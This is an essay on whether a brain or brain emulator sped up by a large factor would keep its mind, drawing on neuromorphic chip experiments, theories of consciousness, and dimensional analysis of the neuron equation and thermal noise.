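Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, connected a chip to a physical machine called the PlayPen. Spikes from the network drive two motors that move a light sensor across a screen, and the sensor's readings return to the network as spikes. To keep up with the chip, the team had to make the moving parts as light and simple as possible. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* describes a later version that uses the type of actuator found in hard drives, which can respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds. The network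 learned to steer the sensor to the brightest spot, but the sensor's quickest corrective swings took about 10 milliseconds each, or ten seconds in the network's own time, so the chip could control this environment only "in slow motion". This would have been harder with the older BrainScaleS-1, which lacked a link with short and predictable delays. At its 10,000-fold speed, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond amounts to a second of model time.

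A fast chip can process some events in the ordinary world more easily than a slow one. Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, connected two microphones, 51 millimetres apart, directly to the neuron circuits of BrainScaleS-2. A clap from one side reaches the nearer microphone up to 149 microseconds before the other. This gap is hard to detect for neurons with ordinary biological time constants, and animals rely on specialised nerve pathways to do it. For neurons a thousand times faster, the gap is equivalent to 149 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. The network computed the clap's direction, and a motor turned a model owl towards it. The command left the chip half a millisecond after the sound arrived, and the motor accounted for most of the total response time. After each clap, the program ignored new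 sounds for 200 milliseconds, more than three minutes in model time, to let the system settle.

The surroundings have no single speed. Dennett referred specifically to the events that matter to a creature, and a faster creature could take an interest in events too quick to matter to people.

A fast chip can also lose most of its advantage when exchanging data with an ordinary computer. In *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*, Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2016) used Spikey, the 10,000-fold chip, to record more than 100 days of biological time from small networks. The chip ran for less than 15 minutes, but interfacing with it cut the speedup to about 50. At that rate, 100 days of biological time take two days. The host computer spent most of the time translating descriptions of the networks into settings for the chip and converting spike times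 in both directions. The connection was also too slow to transfer spikes as the chip ran, so memory beside the chip stored the incoming and outgoing spikes. Similarly, in *A Spiking Central Pattern Generator for the control of a simulated lamprey* (2021), Intel's digital Loihi chip ran ten seconds of a network's activity in about one second, but set-up and spike transfer took up most of the total time.

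The figure of 50 measures how quickly the researchers got their results. During each run, Spikey's neurons still ran 10,000 times faster than biology. If such a network had a mind, the host computer's delays would mostly fall between its runs, but it would experience the slowness of the PlayPen's motors.

### Four ways to connect a fast mind to a slow world

An emulated human running at k = 1,000 could be connected to an accelerated virtual world, as in the Pong and bee experiments. A simulation that normally shows 60 images a second would have to produce 60,000, and the other people in it would have to be equally fast. The mind would then get the same input that its slow original would get in that virtual world, and both Dennett and the functionalist would expect it to do just as well. However, it would be isolated from the world outside. For the mind, a daily newspaper from outside would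 arrive once every two years and nine months, and it could not speed up events there, however much more thinking it did between issues.

Buffering, the method used with Spikey, would let a sped-up mind communicate with ordinary people. A device records someone's ten-second answer and plays it to the mind in 10 milliseconds. The voice sounds normal, but the mind has waited nearly three hours of its own time for it. Talking to people would be like exchanging letters, with no chance to interrupt or nod along. Buffering would not help with the falling cup, which would reach the floor before the recording was complete.

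The mind could also slow to human speed during conversations, so that it received ordinary sights and sounds, and run faster the rest of the time. When it sped up again, people's voices would seem to stop mid-word. An emulator built like BrainScaleS-2 could not slow to human speed, because its circuits run about eleven times faster than living neurons even at the longest membrane time constant the chip allows. Slowing down would also require all the circuits' other durations to lengthen by the same factor as the membrane time constant.

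A digital simulation could keep pace with a human conversation more easily, by calculating 10 milliseconds of brain activity in 10 microseconds, waiting for the next 10 milliseconds of conversation to arrive, and repeating. On average, it would run at human speed, and the person it was talking to would not notice the pauses. Someone who doubts that a mind survives being paused would have to doubt that this one survives, since it would pause a hundred times a second.

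The economist Robin Hanson discusses another option, giving a fast mind a small body, in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated people, or ems. The minimum time a limb needs to swing back and forth is roughly proportional to its length. At k = 1,000, a body 1.7 metres tall would shrink to 1.7 millimetres. Its limbs could then respond about as promptly as the mind expected, if the mind's hardware were close enough to keep signal delays short. The PlayPen's builders cut the weight of its parts for a similar reason.

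Even with a tiny body, not everything would feel normal. A millimetre is to this body what a metre is to a person. Falling that far takes 14 milliseconds by the clock, or 14 seconds for the mind, so gravity would seem a thousand times weaker. People would look more than a kilometre tall and would hardly seem to move. A full-sized cup falling from a table would take seven and a half minutes of the mind's time to reach the floor.

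## The view that a mind needs particular physical rates

If a brain, its body and everything around it sped up together, neither the functionalist nor Dennett would expect the mind to be impaired. One could still object that some things happen only at certain speeds, and that experience may be one of them. The usual example is light. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), imagine a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark. Pinker's magnet is a later version of this example.

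A hand moves a magnet back and forth about once a second. Visible light oscillates roughly 400 to 790 trillion times a second, so the magnet is too slow to produce it by a factor of several hundred trillion, which the Churchlands round to 10¹⁵. The magnet's waves are about 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

The Churchlands told the story to rebut Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle reasons that handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning, so running a program is not enough for a mind. A critic of Maxwell could have reasoned that forces are not enough for brightness, so electricity and magnetism are not enough for light, and could have offered the dark room as proof. If Maxwell had replied that the magnet was moving far too slowly, the critic could have said that frequency was irrelevant because the room already contained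 everything the theory required. Searle gives much the same reply when people object that his room is slow. The critic would have been wrong about light, and the Churchlands conclude that Searle's room does not settle whether running a program is enough for a mind.

*Could a machine think?*, which MIT reprinted for a philosophy course in 2015, does not hold that a brain has a minimum speed. It discusses Searle's idea of a gymnasium full of people acting out a network of neurons. A faithful version would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths, and would be very slow. The paper argues that if somebody assembled it anyway, the natural assumption would be that it could think.

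Still, the magnet shows how a phenomenon can depend on an absolute rate, a number of events per second. The rate can also be too high. If everything that oscillates in a lamp went a thousand times faster, the lamp would give off X-rays and look dark.

But electromagnetic waves exist at any frequency, and Maxwell could truthfully have said that the dark room was full of them. Only their visibility is limited to certain frequencies, and the eye sets those limits. Light arrives in packets called photons, whose energy is proportional to their frequency, and a photon needs a certain energy to change the shape of a pigment molecule in the retina. Anyone who thinks that minds exist only at certain speeds has to find something that limits minds to those speeds, as the pigment limits which frequencies we can see.

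### Biological time

Many objections to fast artificial minds are objections to artificial minds in general. Suppose one emulator reproduces a human brain at biological speed, and another is identical but runs a thousand times faster. People who think neither has a mind would object at any speed, so for them the remaining question is whether a living brain would stop having a mind if it somehow ran faster.

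The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that brains and computers differ in how they depend on time. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that only the order of the steps matters in a computation, while for living things time is "physical, continuous and inescapable". An organism is always falling apart and has to keep rebuilding itself. He adds that experience flows instead of jumping from one state to the next.

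An accelerated emulator is still continuous, since its voltages change smoothly and never pause. Seth's objection about sequence therefore applies to numerical simulations at any speed, but not to the emulator.

The point about decay is a stronger objection to emulators, because chips do not rebuild themselves. Seth cites Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear waste from their own metabolism. A chip could copy the spikes, but it would have no metabolic waste to clear. An emulator running at biological speed has the same shortcoming, so speeding it up does not cause the problem.

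If all the chemistry in living tissue ran a thousand times faster, the tissue would decay and repair itself a thousand times faster, so it would be as close to death at every stage as ordinary tissue is. I see no reason in the argument from decay to think it would lack a mind.

The case is different if only signalling speeds up. At k = 1,000, a protein that lasts a week would last 19 years of model time, and each hour of model time would include a thousandth of the usual repair. If the effort of staying alive gives experience its character, as Seth believes, such a brain's experience might lose some of that character. But the loss would come from changing the ratio between signalling and repair, which uniform rescaling does not do.

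In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth separates the view that consciousness depends on things only certain materials can do, such as precise timing, from the view that it depends on the living material itself. He leans towards the second. He thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based.

Field theories hold that the physical basis of consciousness is the electromagnetic field that active neurons produce. Seth mentions a version by Johnjoe McFadden and a related proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, who traces feeling to the electrical potentials across the membranes of bacteria. Lane thinks that strong fields in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, may influence the firing of neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields.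 Campero and colleagues list another version, in which the topology of the field (the features of its shape that survive stretching) constrains consciousness.

Under these theories, a chip would not have a mind at any speed. Its wires and capacitors lie in flat, regular rows, so its field is nothing like that of a folded cortex, even if every voltage matches a neuron's. Whether living tissue would still have a mind if it ran faster depends on which features of the field matter. Its electric field would go through the same shapes sooner, which should satisfy a theory based on topology. Its magnetic field would grow stronger because the currents would be larger, so a theory that considers the relative strength of the two fields could limit how much the tissue could speed up.

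### Rhythms and coincidences

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, emphasises large-scale rhythms, the brain waves that electrodes on the scalp pick up. These come partly from movements of ions too weak to set off a spike. He conjectures that felt experience depends on these diffuse waves combined with the targeted signals that neurons send one another. At any moment a person has something in focus and other things in the background, with mood and tiredness affecting the whole experience. He thinks this is what one would expect of a brain whose overall state all the senses can disturb at once.

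Much of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies. When researchers moved shapes past a fly, they found brain activity at 20 to 30 hertz that seemed to accompany attention. It changed with reward and with the object's shape, and it was much weaker in a sleep-like state, whereas a slower wave was not much weaker. In a later experiment, flies saw two objects flickering at different rates, so the team could tell from a fly's brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. After the team paired the smaller one with artificial stimulation of a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and the 20-to-30-hertz rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

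At k = 1,000, the rhythm would run at 20,000 to 30,000 hertz. Each neuron would fire at the same point in the cycle as before, and the rhythm could still synchronize with the flicker if the flicker sped up too. Whether anything is lost depends on whether the frequency itself matters. Rhythms of tens of hertz seem to accompany attention in people and in flies, whose brains have only about 200,000 neurons. This might be because attention needs that frequency, but fly and human neurons also have similar membranes, which could produce similar rhythms even if the frequency didn't matter.

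Godfrey-Smith reports an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who pointed out that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker at various frequencies. If brain rhythms mattered so much to experience, this flicker should have obvious effects on it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. He allows that an artificial system could have analogues of the rhythms if its hardware really has them and does not just represent them.

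Godfrey-Smith also denies that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain is possible. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy works slightly differently, and if the process underlies an experience, the experience is slightly different too. David Chalmers objected that brains are noisy, so a copy that differs from the original only within the range of that noise is as good as the original. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons change with everything they do, so small differences build up. By his standard, a thousandfold speedup is an enormous change in how long processes take, though the same processes still coincide. The millisecond example suggests that the fast system's experiences would differ in how long they last, which is compatible with its having a mind.

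For Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, coincidence is the crucial requirement. Suppose that seeing a red ball roll past has three ingredients, one each for the colour, the shape and the motion. Within a short window of time, all three may be present at once, or each may come and go before the next arrives. Bennett calls the requirement that they coincide Chord, and the looser requirement that each occurs somewhere in the window Arpeggio. With p for an ingredient and u for a moment in the window, they are:

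Chord: there is a u at which every p holds.

Arpeggio: for every p, there is a u at which it holds.

Anything that meets Chord also meets Arpeggio, but not the other way round. Bennett proves that if a machine can have at most c ingredients active at once, it cannot meet Chord for an experience that needs more than c ingredients, however long the window. For a processor that updates one neuron at a time, c is 1.

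Bennett measures windows in steps, and each step is a change in the system's state, so no time passes if nothing changes. Because the theory does not refer to seconds, an emulator that satisfies Chord at biological speed also satisfies it at ten thousand times that speed. A simulation that updates neurons one at a time fails Chord however fast its processor is. A defender of the simulation could reply that its memory holds the voltages of all the neurons while the processor updates one of them. The dispute would then be about whether a stored value counts as an active ingredient.

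Bennett's evidence for Chord comes from recordings of synchrony. Distant areas of the cortex briefly synchronised when people consciously saw a stimulus but not when masking kept them from seeing it, although local activity was similar in both cases. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse triggers a strong brain response that does not spread. Bennett treats Chord as a working hypothesis and says this evidence does not prove it. The evidence is indirect, since two rhythms can stay in step without peaking at the same moment. Uniform rescaling would preserve both kinds of synchrony.

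### The time grain of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, includes a rule for choosing a timescale. The theory identifies an experience with a system's cause-effect structure, which is how the system's present state constrains its past and future states. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure would be lost if the system were divided into parts. Because the structure depends on physical connections, two systems can go through the same states in the same order but differ in Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three small networks that count to eight in the same way but have different wiring and different cause-effect structures.

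Φ also depends on the interval over which one looks for causes and effects. Over a hundredth of a millisecond, hardly any neuron has time to affect another, so the parts of a brain look almost independent. Over ten seconds, so much happens, some of it random, that the state at the start reveals little about the state at the end. Φ peaks at some interval in between, and according to the theory, only that interval is the grain of the system's experience.

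To calculate Φ, one needs the probability that a system in state s will be in state s′ after an interval τ. Uniform rescaling gives:

P_fast(s′ after τ/k, given s) = P_slow(s′ after τ, given s)

Every number that goes into Φ is therefore the same for the fast system at τ/k as for the slow system at τ. If the peak for a brain is at 100 milliseconds, it moves to 0.1 milliseconds when k is 1,000, and its height doesn't change. The grain shrinks by a factor of k, and according to the theory the fast system has the same experience.

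This assumes that random disturbances speed up along with everything else, and that no other way of dividing the system gives a higher Φ. The theory compares all possible divisions, and a chip's transistors affect one another on their own timescales. Campero and colleagues explain that Φ stays low at every level in a conventional computer because everything passes through components such as a serial processor. An emulator has a separate circuit for each neuron, which should allow a higher Φ, but large Heidelberg systems send spikes through shared digital links where a brain has separate fibres. These differences from a brain would exist even if the emulator ran at biological speed.

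### Which versions require an absolute rate

The table shows what would happen to each requirement if a living brain and its surroundings ran k times faster.

| Version | What a mind requires | Effect of uniform speedup | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Living matter that maintains itself | None, if repair keeps pace | Material |
| Field theories | A field like the brain's | Same electric pattern, stronger magnetic field | Material, possibly absolute rate |
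| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale rhythms | Frequencies k times higher | Relative timing, unless the hertz matter |
| Bennett | Ingredients that coincide | None | Relative timing |
| Integrated information theory | An integrated cause-effect structure | Grain k times shorter | Relative timing and physical wiring |

Suber asked whether a critical speed for minds would be a constant of nature, and none of these versions supplies such a constant. An absolute rate could also matter because of how brains happen to be built. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some configurations worked only at certain room temperatures, and others relied on where components lay relative to the power supply. Evolution may have left brains dependent on similar accidents. For example, neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads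 freely through cell membranes. If spikes sped up and the gas did not, the brain would work differently. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could speed up a real brain uniformly, but not to think that a uniformly faster brain would have no mind.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can accept requirements about relative timing, because uniform rescaling preserves it. Bennett's demand for real parallelism is harder for them to accept, since they usually treat serial and parallel machines as equivalent if they carry out the same computation. Campero and colleagues think that such a condition, like a condition on timing, violates the letter of functionalism but not its spirit.

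In *Implementing artificial consciousness*, Dung and Kersten (2024) use a dilemma to argue against further conditions on hardware. They accept that some conditions are necessary, because otherwise almost any object would count as running almost any program. They call a condition lightweight if it only excludes such absurd cases, and substantive if it denies consciousness to systems that would otherwise qualify. Their main target is a set of substantive conditions that Shiller proposed, including the condition that a system's parts must persist over time.

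Some might accept that the right computation is enough for a mind but add that it must run at roughly the speed of a brain. If nothing counts as computation unless it runs at that speed, ordinary laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If the speed requirement applies only to the computations behind consciousness, it needs a justification, because this view treats consciousness as computation like any other. Dung and Kersten compare a special requirement for consciousness to using one standard for what makes up a house when the parts are wooden and another when they are concrete.

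The dilemma is not a problem for people who deny that computation is enough for consciousness. Dung and Kersten say little against the views that consciousness depends on detailed biological functions such as metabolism or that it requires biological material, and Seth holds a view of this kind. Someone who holds either view can deny that any emulator is conscious without taking a position on speed.

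Dung and Kersten also point out that the opening of ion channels depends on what a neuron is made of, but the timing and rate of its spikes do not, so silicon circuits can have them too. The neurons in the Heidelberg bee circuit fired about a thousand times as often as a real insect's. The chip still steered the virtual bee home because the bee's world had sped up too, which suggests that the number of spikes per second was not part of the computation.

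## When a faster process counts as the same process

We need a standard for when two processes at different speeds are the same process before we can call the bee circuit's flight the same as a real bee's, only faster. Engineers have such a standard because they test small models of ships and aircraft and need to know when the full-size craft will behave like the model. The standard comes from dimensional analysis, which uses the units of physical quantities to work out how they depend on one another.

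The number that expresses a duration depends on the unit. A membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds is also 0.02 seconds or 20,000 microseconds. If the effect of a spike at a synapse fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the membrane's time constant is four times as long in any unit. The 4 is a dimensionless ratio, meaning that its units have cancelled. An equation that correctly describes a physical system can always be written so that it holds in any units, and *Dimensional Analysis* (Bridgman, 1922) works out the consequences.

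His first example is a pendulum. The time t of a swing might depend on the string's length l, the bob's mass m, the acceleration due to gravity g and the angle θ of the swing. If someone switches from kilograms to grams, the number for m becomes a thousand times larger and the number for t stays the same. No other quantity on the list involves mass, so nothing could compensate, and m cannot affect t. Metres occur in both l and g, and they cancel only in the quotient l/g, which is in seconds squared. Therefore:

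t = √(l/g) · f(θ)

The method does not reveal the function f, which is close to 2π for small swings.

The physicist Edgar Buckingham stated the general rule in 1914. If n quantities depend on one another and measuring them takes u basic units, their relation can be rewritten as a relation between n − u independent dimensionless ratios. The pendulum has five quantities and three units, which leaves two ratios, t/√(l/g) and θ. The theorem is named after Buckingham, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare, Aimé Vaschy published a version in 1892 and Dimitri Riabouchinsky another in 1911.

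Two pendulums that start at the same angle therefore go through the same swing at different speeds. Sterrett, in *Physically Similar Systems*, describes how a character in one of Galileo's dialogues uses this to measure a string whose top is out of sight. He hangs a weight from a string one braccio long (roughly an arm's length) and counts 240 swings while a friend counts 20 swings of the long string. The short pendulum swings 12 times as fast, so the long string must be 12², or 144, braccia long. In effect, the short pendulum is the long one with an acceleration factor of 12.

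### A model aircraft

The drag R on an aircraft depends on its speed v, its length l, and the density d and viscosity μ of the air (viscosity is a fluid's internal friction). Five quantities in three units leave two ratios:

R/(d·v²·l²) and d·v·l/μ

The ratio on the right is the Reynolds number, which compares the air's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it. If a model has the same shape and Reynolds number as the aircraft, the ratio that contains the drag is also the same, so engineers can calculate the aircraft's drag from the drag they measure on the model. Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, compare friction measurements from a 34-metre pipe at Princeton weighing about 25 tons with those from a 28-centimetre tube in Oregon weighing about an ounce. Where the Reynolds numbers overlap, the results agree to within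 about 2 percent.

Bridgman calculates that a one-tenth-scale model in ordinary air has to move ten times as fast as the aircraft. The air then covers a tenth of the distance at ten times the speed, so each swirl behind the wing forms and breaks away in a hundredth of the time. The model's airflow is a copy of the aircraft's with k = 100.

This only works if the list of quantities is complete. For an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, the model would have to move at 1,000, about three times the speed of sound. At that speed the drag also depends on how the air compresses. The list left this out because it hardly matters at 100 metres per second. Adding the speed of sound to the list adds a third ratio, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound, and this ratio is different for the fast model. Bridgman explains that engineers avoid this problem because, once an aircraft is fast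 enough, R/(d·v²·l²) becomes nearly constant and the Reynolds number stops mattering much. They had to learn this from experiments.

*Similarity theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the general standard that two phenomena are similar if and only if all their corresponding dimensionless quantities are equal. Measurements of one then convert into measurements of the other, much as feet convert into metres.

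### The neuron equation without milliseconds

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the membrane equation together with a threshold and a reset. With τ for the time constant C/g, and J for I/g, which is the input expressed as a voltage, the equation is:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + J(t)

Now measure time in membrane time constants by writing s = t/τ:

dV/ds = −(V − E) + J

If time is measured in units of the neuron's time constant, τ, the firing time is the same whatever the value of τ. Suppose a constant input would drive the voltage to twice the threshold's distance from rest if the neuron didn't fire. Starting from rest, the neuron fires after ln 2, or about 0.69, time constants. This is about 14 milliseconds if τ is 20 milliseconds and 14 microseconds if τ is 20 microseconds.

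To show that the whole history of the fast neuron is a sped-up copy of the slow one's, take the slow neuron's voltage V_slow(t) and define V_fast(t) = V_slow(kt). The new curve rises and falls k times as steeply, so multiplying its slope by τ/k gives the same result as multiplying the slow curve's slope by τ:

(τ/k) · dV_fast/dt = −(V_fast − E) + J(kt)

This is the equation of a neuron whose time constant is k times shorter and whose input runs k times faster. For a given starting voltage it has only one solution, so the fast neuron has to follow V_fast. Its voltage at time t equals the slow neuron's voltage at time kt.

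The result extends to networks. With k = 1,000, a neuron that fires at 100 milliseconds in the slow network fires at 100 microseconds in the fast one. If the time its spike takes to reach the next neuron shrinks from 1.5 milliseconds to 1.5 microseconds, the spike arrives at 101.5 microseconds instead of 101.5 milliseconds. The synapse's effect also fades a thousand times faster, so the next neuron receives a sped-up copy of its original input, and the same proof applies to it. Repeating this argument for each spike in order covers the whole network, provided that the pause after each spike is also k times shorter and signals from outside come k times faster.

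### Leaving the synapse behind

The table gives the durations for a network with k = 1,000 and for one in which an engineer speeds up everything except the synapses.

| | Slow network | Everything 1,000 times faster | Synapses left as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane time constant | 20 milliseconds | 20 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
| Synaptic time constant | 5 milliseconds | 5 microseconds | 5 milliseconds |
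| Delay between neurons | 1.5 milliseconds | 1.5 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| Synapse divided by membrane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Delay divided by membrane | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Three durations measured in the same unit have two independent ratios between them, and uniform rescaling preserves both. Speeding up everything except the synapses by a factor of a thousand makes one of those ratios a thousand times larger.

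Suppose an arriving spike raises J by an amount J₀, which then fades exponentially. With r for the synaptic time constant divided by the membrane's, the voltage rises at most by:

J₀ · r^(1/(1 − r))

When r is 0.25, the voltage rises by only 16 percent of J₀, because the input fades before the membrane can follow it. When r is 250, the membrane has time to follow the input, and the voltage rises by 98 percent of J₀. Each spike therefore moves the voltage six times as far. Its effect also lasts much longer, since 5 milliseconds on the clock are 5 seconds of model time. If an input neuron fires ten times per second of model time, the effect of each spike no longer fades before the next one arrives, and the average input is a thousand times stronger.

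The engineer could restore the average by making every synapse a thousand times weaker, but this would not restore the neuron's sensitivity to timing. In the slow network, two spikes that arrive together raise the voltage 80 percent higher than two that arrive 50 milliseconds apart. With fast neurons and slow synapses, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. A network that relied on neurons responding to coincidences would stop working, although every neuron had become faster.

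The Heidelberg designers avoid this by shrinking the synaptic time constants too. When Billaudelle and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple images, they set both constants to 5 microseconds, and the network took less than 10 microseconds per image, a time proportional to the two constants. On the older Spikey chip, signal speed fixed the delay between neurons at about one millisecond of model time, regardless of what the network required. Because of this delay and a shortage of neurons, Jeltsch and colleagues had to modify their original network to run a synfire chain, a series of groups of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Volleys of spikes still travelled down the chain, but the chip separated the volleys that survived from those that died out less sharply than a simulation did. The team attributed this to the smaller groups and to variation among the circuits,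 so it isn't clear that the delay did any harm.

Two systems with feedback can behave alike even when the ratios of their time constants differ. According to *Similarity and dimensional relationships in control systems*, such a system's behaviour may depend on fewer numbers than it has independent ratios. Matching every ratio guarantees the same behaviour, but a brain might behave the same with some ratios mismatched, as an aircraft's drag at high speed changes little with Reynolds number.

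### Changing pace partway through

In the synapse example, some parts of the system speed up more than others. A system can also speed up as a whole by a factor that changes over time. Suppose a woman reads for an hour and then hums for an hour. In a sped-up version, her entire brain and surroundings run a thousand times faster while she reads and ten times faster while she hums. The reading takes 3.6 seconds and the humming takes six minutes.

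At every moment, the ratios between her time constants are unchanged, and the proof above still works if we replace kt with a steadily increasing function of t. She goes through the same states in the same order and notices nothing odd about either activity. Yet the two versions are not similar by the standard of Newton, who Sterrett thinks was the first to write of "similar systems". He required corresponding motions to take "proportional times", but the two activities originally took an hour each and now take 3.6 seconds and six minutes.

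For a functionalist, the order of the states is enough, so their relative durations need not be preserved. But if experience lasts as long as the physical process behind it, the humming has grown from half of the woman's experience to 99 percent of it. Numerical simulations routinely change the relative durations of states, because their pace varies with the workload.

### Speeding up everything

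The French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined everything in the universe, including himself, his bed and his rulers, becoming a thousand times larger overnight (reproduced in English in the Net Advance of Physics' *Relativity of Space*, 2013). He would wake up and notice no change, because whatever he might measure with would have grown in the same proportion. He concluded that it would be better to say that "nothing at all has happened". Elsewhere he applied the argument to time. If every process slowed down, and every clock with it, nobody could tell, even if the slowing were uneven.

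In a note to the English passage, the editor raises an objection that goes back to Galileo. Someone a thousand times larger in every dimension would have a billion times the volume but only a million times the bone cross-section. Even if gravity stayed the same, each square centimetre of bone would carry a thousand times the weight, which Poincaré would surely notice. The editor wonders whether he meant the constants of nature to change as well. The physicist Richard Tolman later tried to make the relativity of size a basic principle of physics. Jalloh (2024) reconstructs the debate that followed between 1914 and 1917 and describes Tolman's attempt as a failure. Bridgman wrote his book to clear up the confusion it left.

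Time raises the same difficulty. A cup falls from a table in a thousandth of the usual time only if gravity is a million times stronger. Speeding up everything therefore means changing the constants of nature too, each by a power of k that depends on its units. The result is the old universe described with a different second. It is hard to see in what sense it would be faster, and Poincaré's conclusion that nothing has happened seems right.

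This conclusion doesn't transfer to accelerated minds. The Heidelberg chip runs in a world that has not sped up, and anyone in the laboratory can time the simulated bee's flight. If the bee could think, it might be unable to detect its speed from inside the simulation, but that speed would still be a physical fact, unlike the speed of Poincaré's universe. The functionalist is left with the weaker claim that the subject could not notice the change, which helps only together with the premise about unnoticeable differences.

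### From similar dynamics to the same mind

Buckingham, as quoted by Sterrett, calls two systems physically similar "as regards this relation" when the same equation holds between their corresponding quantities. Systems that are similar in one respect can differ in others, as when a model aircraft is similar to an airliner as regards drag but can't carry passengers. The neuron equation relates voltages, inputs and spike times, so the fast network is similar to the slow one as regards those. To conclude that it has the same mind, we must also assume that a mind depends on nothing else, or at least on nothing else that rescaling changes.

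Dimensional analysis cannot supply that premise, because it starts from a list of relevant quantities that must be found some other way. Bridgman discusses a weightless drop of liquid that wobbles between a ball and an egg shape. The time of a wobble depends on the drop's surface tension, density and radius. Bridgman leaves the shape of the atoms off the list, even though the forces between atoms cause the surface tension, because people found that drops of quite different liquids wobble in the same time if those three quantities agree. He also says that "the philosopher in his armchair" could not solve a different problem, about heat.

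An engineer can check which ratios matter for an aircraft because a balance measures the drag directly. The equivalent experiment for minds would compare two systems with the same ratios but different speeds to see whether their experiences differ. However, the only evidence of experience would be what the subjects say and do, which on every view should be the same in both systems.

All of these views can accept the proof about the fast neuron, but they differ over which durations must keep their ratios for the faster process to count as the same. For a functionalist, the durations inside the system are enough, and a uniform speedup keeps their ratios the same. Dennett would add the durations of outside events that matter to the creature. A person with half a second to step out of the way of a car has 25 membrane time constants of 20 milliseconds. Speeding up the brain alone a thousandfold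 raises that to 25,000, and speeding up the car by the same factor brings it back to 25. Someone who thinks a mind needs particular physical rates would add a fixed duration T that does not change with the system. If T were 10 milliseconds, the membrane's time constant would go from 2T to 0.002T, and speeding up the car would not change that.

Bridgman also shows that checking units can sometimes reveal a missing quantity. The time two stars take to circle each other can't be calculated from only their masses and the distance between them, because no combination of kilograms and metres gives seconds. The gravitational constant is missing. Bridgman worried about cases in which a constant is missing but the units still balance. The equations for spikes balance without T, and the chips produce roughly the right spikes without it, so there is no sign that T matters to spikes. But nobody has an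 equation that gives a subject's experience in terms of physical quantities, so we can't check whether its units balance without T. The success of the neuron equation is therefore weak evidence against T as a condition on experience.

Opponents of functionalism could try to avoid choosing which quantities must match by requiring that all of them do. Bolster and colleagues point out that complete similarity is impossible in practice unless the two systems are identical. No accelerated brain could meet this standard, but neither could an ordinary brain from one hour to the next, and most people would say that the ordinary brain still has the same mind. Someone who thinks a faster brain does not have the same mind would have to name a quantity that the speedup changes and explain why a mind depends on it.

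## Physical quantities that do not scale with speed

The proof about the fast neuron assumes that an engineer can give every capacitance, conductance and delay whatever value the speedup requires. But some quantities are fixed, such as the thermal energy at a given temperature, the speed of light and the size of an atom. When everything else speeds up, these fixed quantities can change the ratios that uniform rescaling is meant to preserve. If speeding up a brain did destroy its mind, those changed ratios could be the cause.

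### Thermal noise

Heat keeps the charges in every conductor moving at random, so the voltage on a capacitor connected to one is never quite steady. It fluctuates around its average by a typical amount of:

V_noise = √(k_B · T / C)

T is the temperature in kelvins, C is the capacitance, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), which is unrelated to the acceleration factor k. At room temperature, the voltage on a 1-picofarad capacitor fluctuates by about 64 microvolts.

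Conductance does not appear in the formula, although the noise comes from the conductor. A larger conductance weakens the fluctuations at each frequency but lets the voltage follow faster ones, and the two effects cancel. If an engineer makes a neuron a thousand times faster by raising its conductance alone, the noise therefore stays the same size and fluctuates a thousand times faster, as uniform rescaling requires. If the speedup comes entirely from a smaller capacitor, the noise grows by a factor of √1,000, or about 32.

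The Heidelberg circuits get most of their speed from small capacitors. A neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads has about 4.6 microvolts of thermal noise, and the 2.47-picofarad circuit on BrainScaleS-2 has about 41. Cooling the chip would reduce the noise, but it would have to run below 4 kelvin to match the neuron.

Raising the signal voltages is easier. In the doctoral thesis *Large-Scale Experiments on Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt (2024) emulates a patch of cortex on BrainScaleS-1 and stretches the model's voltages over as much of the chip's range as the circuits allow. The 15 millivolts between a neuron's resting voltage and its threshold become about 64 on the chip. Each neuron is also built from eight connected circuits, whose capacitances add up. With the larger of the two capacitors in each circuit, the total is about 17 picofarads and the noise on the chip is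 15 microvolts. On the model's scale, that is 3.6 microvolts, slightly less than in the living neuron, and it would be about 13 with the smaller capacitor.

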